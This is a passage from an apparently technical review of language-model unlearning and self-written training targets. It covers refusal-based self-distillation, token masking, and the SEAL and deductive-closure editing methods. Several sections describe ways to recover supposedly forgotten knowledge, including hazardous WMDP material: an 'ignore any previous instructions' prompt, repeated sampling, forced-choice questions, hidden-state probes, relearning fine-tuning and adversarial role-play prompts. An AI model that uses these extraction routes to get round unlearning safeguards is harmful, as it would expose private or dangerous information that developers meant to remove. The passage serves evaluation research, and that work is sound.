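The results depended heavily on the instruction. With the irrelevant instruction "Shorten your answer", the overlap was still 28.4%. An order to refuse every question did worse than a specific one at both forgetting and retention, with an overlap of 15.7% on Harry Potter and a drop from 84.3% to 50.5% on material the model should have kept. An overly broad instruction can therefore damage ordinary answers without achieving the intended forgetting.

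Distillation made the behaviour harder to switch off. When Zhong and colleagues told the models to ignore any previous instructions, overlap on a larger set of 500 questions rose from 4.5% to 37.6% for the instructed teacher, nearly the level of the original model, but only from 6.0% to 7.3% for the distilled student. The comparison favours the student because it has no instruction to ignore. The researchers acknowledge that a model may refuse to answer and still retain the knowledge. This is a particular concern for a method that trains only the opening token, since a different opening might lead to the old answer. When the researchers asked the model to continue passages instead of answering questions, overlap was 7.1%, compared with 26.5% originally, so some of the effect carried over.

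*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) uses no instruction and edits the teacher's probabilities directly. The teacher reads the text to be forgotten, and the method ranks the text's tokens by the probability the teacher gave them. For the less predictable half, which usually contains names, dates and other specifics, the method sets the probability of the actual token to zero and rescales the rest. It leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged at the other positions, which is meant to preserve ordinary language without a retain set.

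The replacement therefore comes from the tokens the teacher ranked next most likely. If the teacher gives "Kuwait" 0.90, "Basra" 0.06 and "Cairo" 0.04, removing "Kuwait" makes the student's new target 0.60 for "Basra" and 0.40 for "Cairo". If the next most likely token begins a paraphrase of the same fact, the new target still leaks that fact. A second version, for cases where paraphrases must also be forgotten, also removes the teacher's most likely tokens, up to 90% of the total probability.

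One printed example shows how the predictable half can cause trouble. The TOFU author Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951. A model retrained without him gives August 12, 1971, and the model after SHRED gives March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count this as a successful replacement, although the year is correct. The method may have left the year unchanged because it was predictable enough once the text had given the day and month.

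Doing without a retain set also weakened knowledge that the model should have kept. The probability of correct answers about the remaining TOFU authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. The combined usefulness score still rose, because the model became better at answering questions about real authors and world facts, an ability that fine-tuning on TOFU had suppressed. Those gains would not make up for the loss to someone who cares about the remaining authors.

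### A teacher that objects only at the start

Pang and colleagues found a problem that is easy to miss when reading the teacher's replies. They gave two teachers the privacy instruction and asked each where Al-Kuwaiti was born. Both wrote the same polite refusal. In training, however, the teacher assigns probabilities to the tokens of an answer the student wrote, and early on that answer leaks the birthplace.

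The weaker teacher strongly favored a refusal at the first token. But once the text read "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", its probabilities were close to those of a model given no instruction, because a half-finished factual sentence is strong evidence about what comes next. This teacher therefore provided little signal for changing the student's predictions over most of the answer, even at the words that name the city.

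To detect this, Pang and colleagues take the answer that the original model gives and calculate, for each token yₜ,

Δₜ = log P(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Both probabilities come from the teacher, the first with the instruction and the second without. A negative Δₜ means that the instruction makes the leaked token less likely. The supervision signal for positions s to e is the average with its sign reversed:

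SS(s, e) = −(Δₛ + … + Δₑ) / (e − s + 1)

They compute it for the whole answer and for the second half alone. They accept a teacher only if both values, averaged over the forget data, exceed 1. A value of 1 means the instruction cuts the probability of a typical leaked token to about 37% of what it was.

Checking the second-half value screens out teachers that would pass on the overall value alone. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the instruction lowers the probability of the first from 0.90 to 0.00001 but leaves the other nine unchanged. The first token's Δ is about −11.4, so the signal averaged over the whole answer is 1.14, which is high enough to pass, but the signal for the second half is zero.

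The repair is a short round of fine-tuning that strengthens the teacher's refusals when it is given the instruction. For TOFU, it used 20 synthetic examples about other invented people. An outside model, GPT-5.6-Luna, wrote these examples, so the repaired teacher no longer comes entirely from the model itself. For the news articles in MUSE, half of the examples to be refused began with up to 20 tokens of the true continuation, so the teacher learned to refuse even after a leak had started.

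The repair made a large difference when the task was to remove two TOFU authors. Pang and colleagues tested the repair with the loss above and with its reverse, which swaps teacher and student and which they used in their main runs. The table shows how much the student's replies overlapped with the forgotten answers.

| Training | Llama 2 (7B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.985 | 0.933 |
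| Unrepaired teacher, reversed loss | 0.736 | 0.554 |
| Unrepaired teacher, loss as above | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| Repaired teacher, reversed loss | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Repaired teacher, loss as above | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Fine-tuning the teacher did not by itself cause the forgetting. Without its instruction, a repaired teacher still overlapped with the forgotten answers by 0.932.

The direction of the loss matters so much with a weak teacher because of how each form treats tokens that the student almost never produces. Write S(k) and T(k) for the probabilities that student and teacher give to token k. Training pushes the student's score for k in proportion to

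- T(k) − S(k), with the loss as above
- S(k) × [KL(S ‖ T) − log(S(k) / T(k))], with the reversed loss

Suppose a refusal would begin with "I'm", and the student gives this token a probability of 0.0001 while the teacher gives it 0.95. Both put the remaining probability on "Basil". The first loss pushes the student toward "I'm" with a strength of about 0.95, and the reversed loss with about 0.0012, nearly 800 times less. If the teacher differs from the student only at the first token, the reversed loss loses most of the only useful correction.

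Because the weak teacher was reliable at the start, Pang and colleagues also tried training on the first token alone, much as DUET does. This worked badly. For Llama 2, the overlap was 0.917 with the reversed loss and 0.449 with the other loss. Zhong and colleagues got far better results from a single token, but they matched raw scores with a different loss, and their model had not been fine-tuned on the exact sentences it was supposed to forget. Nobody has compared the two methods under the same conditions.

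An overlap of 0.003 is also much too low if the goal is to imitate a model that never saw the data. A Llama 2 model retrained without the two authors had an overlap of 0.408 with the answers, mostly because it wrote similar sentences with different facts. TOFU's statistical test compares the two models more directly, and a p-value near 1 means that it detects no difference between them. The distilled Llama 2 model's p-value was 0.014 with two authors removed, about 10⁻⁹ with ten and 10⁻¹⁷ with twenty. It had learned to refuse very thoroughly, whereas the retrained model still tried to answer.

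### A teacher that completes the leaked name

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, found a closely related failure in models that read both images and text. They used MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people, each with a portrait and a biography. In their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), they tell the teacher that it doesn't recognise the person and should reply only that it doesn't know.

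Suppose the person is called Jasper Norwood and the student has written "The person's name is Jasper". The teacher tends to continue with "Norwood", despite its instruction. Pang and colleagues' weak teacher mostly failed to correct a leak, but here the teacher can also undo some of the forgetting. A separate part of FASD lowers the probability of the name, so after some training the student may give "Norwood" less probability than the teacher does. Training the student to match the teacher would then raise that probability again.

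Chen and colleagues prevent this by masking the name. Before the student sees the teacher's probabilities, the method sets certain tokens to zero and rescales the others:

new T(v) = T(v) / Σ T(u) if v is not blocked, and 0 if it is

where the sum runs over all tokens u that are not blocked. The first token of the name, or of any listed alias, is always on the blocked list. A later token joins the list only when the student has just written everything in the name that comes before it. "Norwood" is therefore unavailable after "Jasper" but allowed elsewhere, so the mask doesn't disturb unrelated uses of the word. If the teacher gives "Norwood" 0.90, a full stop 0.06 and other tokens 0.04, the student's target becomes 0.60 for the full stop and 0.40 for the rest.

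FASD's mask requires a list of the exact strings to be forgotten. It would block "Norwood", but not a description that identifies the same man. The part of the method that lowers the name's probability also needs the true answer, and on retain questions the method gives the teacher the correct answer before computing its probabilities. FASD therefore uses outside information where the model's own targets would be least reliable, and someone has to supply and check that information.

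*CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains on the same kind of images with the same basic loss, but gives more weight to tokens that become less likely when the person's face is replaced. The extra weight helps only if the teacher lowers the probability of those tokens. If the teacher completes "Norwood", the extra weight would reinforce that completion.

Chen and colleagues tested each part of their method on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model by leaving that part out. Each question had four options. The model could reply freely in the standard test but had to name an option in the forced-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%.

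| Version | Standard test | Forced choice | Refusals on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.7% | 64.2% | – |
| Full method | 5.0% | 15.8% | 1.2% |
| Without lowering the name's probability | 42.5% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| Without learning from the teacher | 53.3% | 58.3% | 0.0% |
| Without masking | 16.7% | 21.7% | 0.4% |
| Without training on retain questions | 3.3% | 8.3% | 100.0% |

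The version that learned from the teacher but never lowered the name's probability is the clearest example of a self-authored target hiding knowledge. On open questions it refused almost as well as the full method (a judge model scored them 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5), but it could still pick the right option half the time. The version without retain questions refused every question it should have answered, which is as far as the refusal boundary can move.

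The evidence for masking is weaker. Masking lowered the standard score from 16.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on retain questions from 57.0% to 62.3%. But on forced choice, the version without masking scored closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues treat the lower forced-choice score as better forgetting, but a lower score indicates better forgetting only down to 25%.

### How low the true answer should rank

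The paper's most striking result is that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL fell from 49.17% to 1.67% accuracy on the forget questions in the standard test. That test counts refusals as wrong, so a control model instructed to answer "I don't know" every time scored 0%. The control had forgotten nothing, and it still chose the right option 43% of the time in the forced-choice test.

The forget set has 120 of these questions, so 1.67% means two correct answers, where guessing would give about 30. Either the model refused most of the questions, or it systematically avoided the right option. Systematic avoidance would break Chen and colleagues' own rule that, in a forced choice, the true answer must not usually rank first but must not rank last either. If it ranked last, an attacker could recover it by picking the model's lowest-ranked option. Scholten and colleagues found this weakness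 in NPO.

Refusal is the more likely explanation, because the model received a perfect score for refusing appropriately on open questions and probably behaved similarly here. But the paper gives no forced-choice results or rankings for the 4-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether the model meets the rule. If it had scored 1.67% under forced choice, an attacker who discarded its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing without the model.

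The paper does report the rankings for the 8-billion-parameter model. Of the 120 true answers, 19 ranked first, 36 second, 36 third and 29 last. True answers ranked last almost exactly as often as expected by chance, so this model satisfies the rule. They ranked first somewhat less often than expected, but this helps an attacker little, since discarding the first choice and guessing among the rest raises the success rate only to 28%. When the researchers moved each option through all four positions, the model's accuracy was 27.7%, also close to chance.

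The same model forgot much less on the benchmark's separate test set, which asks reworded questions about the forgotten people and shows altered versions of their portraits. Its accuracy there in the standard test was 40.0%, compared with 60.8% before unlearning. The model scored only 3.9% on paraphrased questions with the original portraits, so rewording alone does not seem to be the cause. The forgetting may have been partly tied to particular images, so that a different picture of Jasper Norwood still led the model to recall what it knew about him. The smaller model's accuracy on this test set was only 7.5%, though refusals could account for that too.

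Chen and colleagues also started the 8-billion-parameter model's reply with "The correct answer is:", which contains no part of the secret, and its accuracy on the forget questions fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. They did not try "The person's name is Jasper", the opening on which their own teacher had failed.

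## Tests for knowledge that remains after unlearning

A model that declines to name Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace may have lost the fact or may only have learned to decline, and its ordinary replies look the same either way. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three outcomes. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the information under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the information's traces inside the network also become weaker. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data, and no family of methods in the survey achieves it.

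Repeated sampling and forced-choice questions test for suppressed answers in the model's output. Hidden-state probes and relearning test for knowledge that may not appear in the output, but they can give false positives.

### Repeated sampling and forced choice

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a single reply per question can miss much of the knowledge that remains after unlearning. The researchers used the unlearning method NPO to make a small Llama model forget 20 authors from the TOFU benchmark, then had another model check whether its replies contained the correct answers. Single replies contained them for 18.6% of the questions, but the figure rose to 75.9% when the researchers drew 64 replies to each question and counted the best one.

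Some of those hits may be luck. A model that guesses correctly one time in 20 has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 64 tries, even if it never learned the fact. The same experiment included RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the network's internal state towards a random vector on forget texts and is designed to leave it unchanged on other texts. The figure for 64 replies was 96.7% after RMU, compared with 84.3% for the original model. Unlearning can't have taught the model more about the authors, so the increase probably comes from more varied guesses or from mistakes by the checking model. Running the same test on a model retrained without the authors would show how many hits to expect from luck.

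If 100 samples contain no leak, the model could still leak on about 3% of attempts. A model that gives empty answers also passes the test, even if it retains the knowledge.

Forced-choice questions get around empty answers and refusals. Chen and colleagues tested a method that steers the model towards refusal by changing its internal activity as it runs. The method did well on open questions, but when the model had to choose among four options, it picked the right one 45.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

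A score near 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems. With 120 questions, a model that still knew 11 answers and guessed the rest would average about 32%. A model that guessed every answer would score that high about once in 20 tests. Choosing among options also requires less of the model than producing an answer, so a model that has lost only that skill can appear to have forgotten the answers.

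### Reading the hidden states

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The decoder converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that the hidden state can still carry information that the decoder's output doesn't reveal.

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the hidden state in some direction raises all scores equally, information stored along that direction never reaches the output. Let ε measure how unequally the scores respond. Under the theorem's assumptions,

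information in the output ≤ ε² × V

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

V and N are two measures of how far apart different secrets lie along the direction, and τ² is the variance of the noise along it. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the secret, but the hidden state can still hold it because the second bound doesn't contain ε. If N is three times τ², the hidden state holds at least one bit of information about the secret.

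The theorem proves only that such concealment is possible. To see whether unlearning produces it, the researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer, called a probe, to produce answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%.

One test question came from a BBC article about Elton John and asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party. The correct answer was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe on one of its last layers produced 2005. Models unlearned with two related methods answered 2000 and 2001, and probes recovered the correct year from them too.

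The wider results on the news articles were similar. Several methods left almost no verbatim copying in the output, but probes reproduced substantial passages from several layers.

On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, RMU seemed to forget more than NPO, with 31.2% accuracy against 42.5%, but the probes extracted more hazardous knowledge from the RMU model. Earlier probes, which only selected among the answer options, had found little in RMU models. A failed probe therefore shows only that one kind of decoder could not find the information.

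A successful probe needs a control because it was trained on most of the forget set and may have learned what typical answers look like. Training the same probe on a model that never saw the data would measure that effect, but the study mainly compares unlearned models with the original. A probe also cannot show that any prompt would make the model use the information the probe detects.

### Relearning

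Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten news articles, then measured verbatim copying across the forget set. The copying score rose from 0.3 to 41.5 for NPO and from 13.9 to 78.9 for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The original model scored 56.3. SimNPO's higher score suggests that fine-tuning retaught the model some of the text, and that the test therefore overstates how much had survived unlearning.

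The design by Deeb and Roger avoids this problem by testing facts that the fine-tuning data do not reveal. Xiao, Xu and colleagues applied this design to WMDP's computer-security questions in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). They unlearned the whole forget set, then fine-tuned the model on 80% of that set and tested it on the other 20%. Unlearning with RMU reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 54.6%. The model regained about 90% of the lost accuracy though fine-tuning had not supplied the answers, which is strong evidence that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

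It is harder to interpret a model that does not relearn. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examined how unlearning had changed each model before trying to reverse it. For every weight θᵢ in the main layers, they calculated how sensitive the model's loss was to that weight:

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

They then measured the relative change in these values between the original and the unlearned model, separately for texts to forget, related texts to keep and general text from Wikipedia. A large change on the Wikipedia text suggests that the method has damaged the model broadly.

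In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP, 11 unlearned models each received the same amount of relearning. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Methods | Change on forget texts | Change on Wikipedia | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that barely changed the model | under 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Five, including RMU and NPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| Three, including gradient ascent | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.000 to 0.012 |

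RMU regained 0.27 and Adaptive RMU, a variant, regained 0.30. The models in the top row regained almost nothing because they had forgotten too little for relearning to restore. The models in the bottom row also regained almost nothing, but because unlearning had broken them. After gradient ascent, for instance, perplexity on Wikipedia text was about a thousand times higher than before. A developer who looked only at the last column could mistake either kind of failure for durable forgetting.

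Removal would be convincing if a model had clearly forgotten, still worked normally and did not recover, but none of the 11 clearly meets all three conditions. A large internal change is not a good sign in itself, since models that changed more on the forget texts tended to regain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65). These results come from one model and one benchmark, and Ataee and Triantafillou found that the same method can change different models in quite different ways.

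Even a model that never saw the data will learn something from the fine-tuning used to test relearning. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, argue that forgetting should be judged partly by how easily a model relearns, compared with a retrained model. They illustrated this with image classifiers that had to forget one class of pictures, which they had altered to make them hard to learn from. They let each network's weights move by the same limited amount and measured how much accuracy on that class returned. Of the approximate unlearning methods they compared, only unlearning by fine-tuning stayed close to the retrained network.

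### Dominant and minor components

Why does so much come back so quickly? Xiao and colleagues looked for an answer in the geometry of the network's internal activity. Across the forget texts, activity varied mostly along a few directions, called dominant components. Many minor components accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Their simplified theory gives

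share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along a component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning reverses 95% of the change along a dominant component, it reverses only about 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method therefore removes the dominant components from the internal activity before computing the unlearning loss, so that the forgetting is directed at the minor ones. They tested it alone and with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an existing technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. They also tested it with MLP Breaking, which makes the output of certain layers unlike their original output. The table gives accuracy on the computer-security questions.

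| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Targeting minor components made little difference to RMU alone, but it helped considerably when combined with CIR. The theory may be right about where fragile changes occur, but changing the loss alone doesn't prevent training from making them. The best combination ended within seven points of guessing, so resistance to relearning varies widely between methods.

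These experiments used forget texts that people or other models had supplied. The theory might also apply to refusals a model writes for itself, since training a model to answer many questions with the same few sentences could mainly change components that many texts share. If so, the refusals would be easy to reverse no matter who wrote them.

### Which self-authored methods have faced these tests

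The table shows which tests appear in the main experiments on four methods that use self-authored targets.

| Method | Repeated sampling | Forced choice | Hidden states | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Model Collapse | Yes | In part | No | No |
| FASD | No | Yes | No | No |
| DUET | No | Multiple choice | No | No |
| Pang and colleagues' method | No | No | No | No |

None of the four was tested there with a hidden-state probe or relearning. DUET's multiple-choice results are encouraging but limited evidence. Zhong and colleagues used it to reduce a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 29.4%, without lowering its general-knowledge score. But RMU reduced accuracy to similar levels in the studies above, and most of the lost accuracy came back. Zhong and colleagues also consider existing tests, including adversarial prompts, insufficient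 to settle whether the knowledge is gone.

Adversarial prompts are the most common check on methods of this kind. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a model on text the model generated, so that it keeps a domain such as medicine and forgets broadly outside it. The evaluation includes prompts that ask the model to play a malicious character. Such prompts can expose a weak refusal, but the knowledge may remain even if they fail to elicit it.

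Pang and colleagues tested their model on plain and adversarial questions about the celebrities in RWKU. After unlearning, its overlap with the correct answers was 5.9% on plain questions and 29.2% on adversarial ones, down from 70.3% and 74.7%. Two other methods, which teach refusal through rewards rather than self-distilled targets, had similar gaps (16.8% and 38.3% for one, 13.1% and 33.2% for the other). NPO, which doesn't teach refusal, scored 39.0% on plain questions and 35.3% on adversarial ones. Refusal training is therefore a likelier cause of the gap than self-distilled targets, though the methods differed in other ways too.

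Xie and colleagues accidentally ran something close to a relearning test when they trained a model on other kinds of names and it regained much of its ability to find people's names. They had no version with externally written data to compare it with on that task.

*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several unlearning methods, including UNDIAL, which uses self-distillation, on the same data, models and training settings. But the methods differ in their losses as well as in where their targets come from, so a difference in their scores would not show the effect of the target source alone.

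The evidence so far does not show that self-authored targets leave more knowledge hidden in a model than other targets. NPO and RMU left plenty of recoverable knowledge when they used externally supplied data. Self-authored methods may do better or worse, but most of the tests that could reveal a difference have not been run.

### Circular evaluation

A test is less informative if it shares a blind spot with the training. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replacement answers and 300 of them leak the birthplace. A filter that catches 80% of the leaks removes 240 answers, which leaves 60 leaks among the remaining 760. An independent grader that also catches 80% would find 48 of these, enough to alert the developer. If the developer reuses the filter as the grader, it finds none, and the measured leak rate is zero when the true rate is about 8%.

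The model can make the same mistake at all three stages. If it fails to match "the capital of the emirate between Iraq and Saudi Arabia" to Kuwait City, it may write that description as a safe replacement, accept it as a training target and then give the trained model full marks for repeating it. A metric can also miss such a description without a judge model, as the word-overlap reward of Scholten and colleagues could. They used sampling and prefilling to obtain answers in different ways, but still graded them by word overlap.

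Chen and colleagues were less exposed to this risk because an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, graded their open answers, and they added ratings from a second outside model and from people. An outside judge can still make mistakes, but it is less likely to share the gaps of the model that wrote the targets.

Evaluations can also be circular for methods with externally supplied targets. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains a model to defeat hidden-state probes, so passing another probe of the same type would be weak evidence of forgetting. Relearning is a more independent check. On TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning, so training against probes brought no advantage. On the news articles, relearning raised verbatim copying to 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The PARS figure is 35% lower than SAM's, although the paper's summary reports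 a 61% reduction.

### A comparison that would isolate the author

An experiment to test whether self-authorship matters would have to change only the author of the targets. Zhu and colleagues nearly did this when they swapped the models that wrote forget sets, but they measured the result with multiple-choice questions. TOFU would allow a stricter version for replacement answers.

1. Fine-tune one model on all 200 authors, and a second copy on the 180 that it should remember.
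2. Have three writers produce replacements for the same forget questions: the first model, the second copy, and an unrelated model of similar ability. People could provide a fourth set.
3. Match the replacements for length, for the proportion of refusals and, as far as possible, for the probability that the first model gives them. Otherwise a difference in style could look like an effect of authorship.
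4. Train identical copies of the first model on each set, with the same method and retain data, and stop when they leak equally often in ordinary replies.
5. Compare the copies by sampling, forced choice, hidden-state probes and relearning on held-out facts. The judges should be unrelated to the writers and should not know which set each model trained on.

The second copy is the most useful control because it shares the first model's architecture and most of its training but has never seen the secrets. If its targets led to less recoverable knowledge than the first model's own targets did, the likely cause would be the first model's knowledge of the secrets when it wrote its targets. All the tests could also be run on the second copy to show how a model without the secrets would score.

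The experiment would need several repetitions. If relearning used 80% of TOFU's 400 forget questions, 80 would be left for testing, and a single run could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. The tests should also cover related knowledge. In the TRIAGE study, RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by 48% and on related subjects such as virology by 28%, but perplexity on Wikipedia did not change.

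### When removing the output is enough

Some researchers do not think unlearning must always remove knowledge from the weights. Scholten and colleagues aim to remove information from the model's output, which they consider more direct and easier to measure than similarity to a retrained model. They add that a model can produce unwanted information it never saw by inferring it from other data. For example, it might guess from Al-Kuwaiti's surname that the birthplace is Kuwait. True forgetting would therefore not guarantee that the birthplace stays out of the model's replies, so someone who wants it kept out has reason to ask for output removal specifically.

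How much removal is needed also depends on who might try to recover the information. Shankar and colleagues consider behavioural suppression sufficient for copyrighted text, where the usual concern is that someone will prompt the model to recite it. They ask for weaker internal traces as well for personal data, and true forgetting for hazardous knowledge, because a determined attacker may have the weights. They warn that suppression may fail even against someone who can only send prompts, if that person searches systematically.

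Ataee and Triantafillou make a related distinction between removing the influence of particular training data and removing a whole concept or capability. Removing a few invented biographies that a model learned during a short fine-tuning run may require only a small internal change, so a small change on TOFU is not necessarily a failure. A small change on WMDP would be more worrying, because hazardous knowledge is spread across much of what the model learned.

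If a company keeps its model's weights private and wants the model to stop reciting song lyrics, removing the lyrics from its outputs is a reasonable goal, and thorough sampling with varied prompts is the appropriate test. The case for this approach is much weaker if the company publishes the weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model. Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the problem entirely. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can undo unlearning, so a company that keeps updating its model would have to repeat the output tests after every update.

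## Experiments with corrections and edits written by the model

A correction can be checked if someone can look up the right fact, whereas unlearning usually has no right answer to check against. In most of the experiments below, people supply the fact and the model writes the material around it, such as restatements, consequences, practice questions and reasoning. This material can make new facts much easier to learn, but it can also put the model's old beliefs into the training data.

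### SEAL: training on self-written notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a training loop called SEAL. They used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions and reference answers. One round works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which the paper calls a self-edit. It writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
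2. For each self-edit, a temporary copy of the model trains on that text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers against the reference answers.
4. For each passage, the self-edit that produced the best-scoring copy becomes a training example, which teaches the original model to write more self-edits like it.

After two rounds, the researchers tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They tried training on one passage at a time and on all 200 together.

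| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Adding implications that the model could already write raised the score from 33.5% to 39.7%, and teaching it to write more useful ones raised it to 47.0%. With single passages, SEAL beat GPT-4.1 by about seven questions, too few to show that SEAL's data were better. Its lead was clearer with 200 passages.

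In SEAL, the model writes its own targets, and the filter scores them using reference answers that people supplied. The filter covers only what its roughly five questions per passage test. If a self-edit contains 20 statements and one is false, the score may not change unless a question concerns that statement. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions for passages that have none. That would remove the outside check and make the evaluation circular.

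The researchers also updated the same model with self-edits for one passage after another. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. SEAL's reward covers only the current passage, so a self-edit that damages older knowledge loses no reward. The researchers propose adding a penalty for such damage. Without that penalty, a developer who makes a series of corrections would need to recheck earlier corrections.

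### Letting the model design its own edits

In SEAL, people write the instruction that tells the model what kind of text to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write these instructions, called templates, and choose training settings such as the learning rate. In each round, the model proposed five templates and filled each one three times for each of 50 passages. The researchers then trained the model on the most successful templates and completions. In one version, they also gave it an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far.

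The table shows accuracy on 200 other passages. "Implications" and "Rewrite" are fixed templates written by people.

| Rounds of training | Implications | Rewrite | Own templates | Own templates with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

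The peak of 45.1% depended partly on human work, because the researchers had started the archive with templates from the SEAL study. The two best templates in the archive were both written by people, and none of the model's own templates beat them. The model's most successful template combined these two, asking for paraphrases followed by implications.

The five templates in a round became more alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they went from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive, and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Without the archive, the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which are poorly suited to recording facts. Cheong and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the selection step, where a template that scores slightly better wins for many passages and then dominates the next round's training data, much as the theory of filtered self-training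 predicts.

The decline of the Rewrite template is more relevant to corrections. Its rewrites became shorter from round to round, and accuracy fell by almost ten points. The researchers suspect that selection favoured short, safe rewrites that left out facts. Unlike Zweiger and colleagues, they excluded the original passage from the training text, and they suggest that including it might prevent the decline. The two studies also used different models and graders, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of including the passage.

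### Edits extended by inference

A correction should change more than one sentence. If a footballer joins Inter Miami, the model should also conclude that the player now competes in Major League Soccer. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, have the model work out such consequences and then train on them. Starting from a seed statement, the model writes statements that follow from it and statements that contradict it. It also estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method then looks for the most probable way of marking the statements true or false:

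score = Π P(mark for statement j), if the marks are consistent, and 0 otherwise

The marks are consistent if a seed marked true has all its implications marked true and all its contradictions marked false. If the seed is marked false, the other statements can be marked either way. The model then trains on the statements marked true. For tests of fact-checking, it also trains on examples that label the remaining statements false.

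Llama 2 (7B) judged 71.7% of claims correctly on CREAK, a benchmark of true and false claims about people and things. After training on 586 statements that it had written and labelled itself, with no outside facts, it judged 83.5% correctly. Without the consistency step, it judged 77.5% correctly. Fine-tuning on 20 claims with human labels gave 77.2%, and combining those claims with the self-written ones gave 84.9%.

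Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The answers in the seeds must be correct with probability at least p*, and seeing a related, correct answer must raise the model's chance of answering the question correctly from p to at least p/p* on average. If p* is 0.8 and p is 0.4, the related answer has to raise the chance to at least 0.5. Outdated knowledge is a hard case for this guarantee because a model that missed a change may be wrong about many related questions at once, which lowers p* for the questions that need correcting.

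In a made-up case, Carmen Montenegro's publisher, Alba Press, moved from Madrid to Lisbon after the model's training data ended. The model writes the seed "Alba Press is in Lisbon" and gives it a 40% chance of being true. It gives 40% to the implication "Alba Press is in Portugal" and 90% to the contradiction "Alba Press is in Madrid". Only two sets of marks matter, the one that accepts the seed and the most probable one that rejects it.

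| Lisbon | Portugal | Madrid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.016 |
| False | False | True | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.324 |

The method chooses the second row, rejects the correct statement and trains on the outdated one. For edits, Akyürek and colleagues avoid this by fixing the seed as true. The first row is then the only consistent choice, and the model learns the new city.

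### How an outdated belief gets trained in

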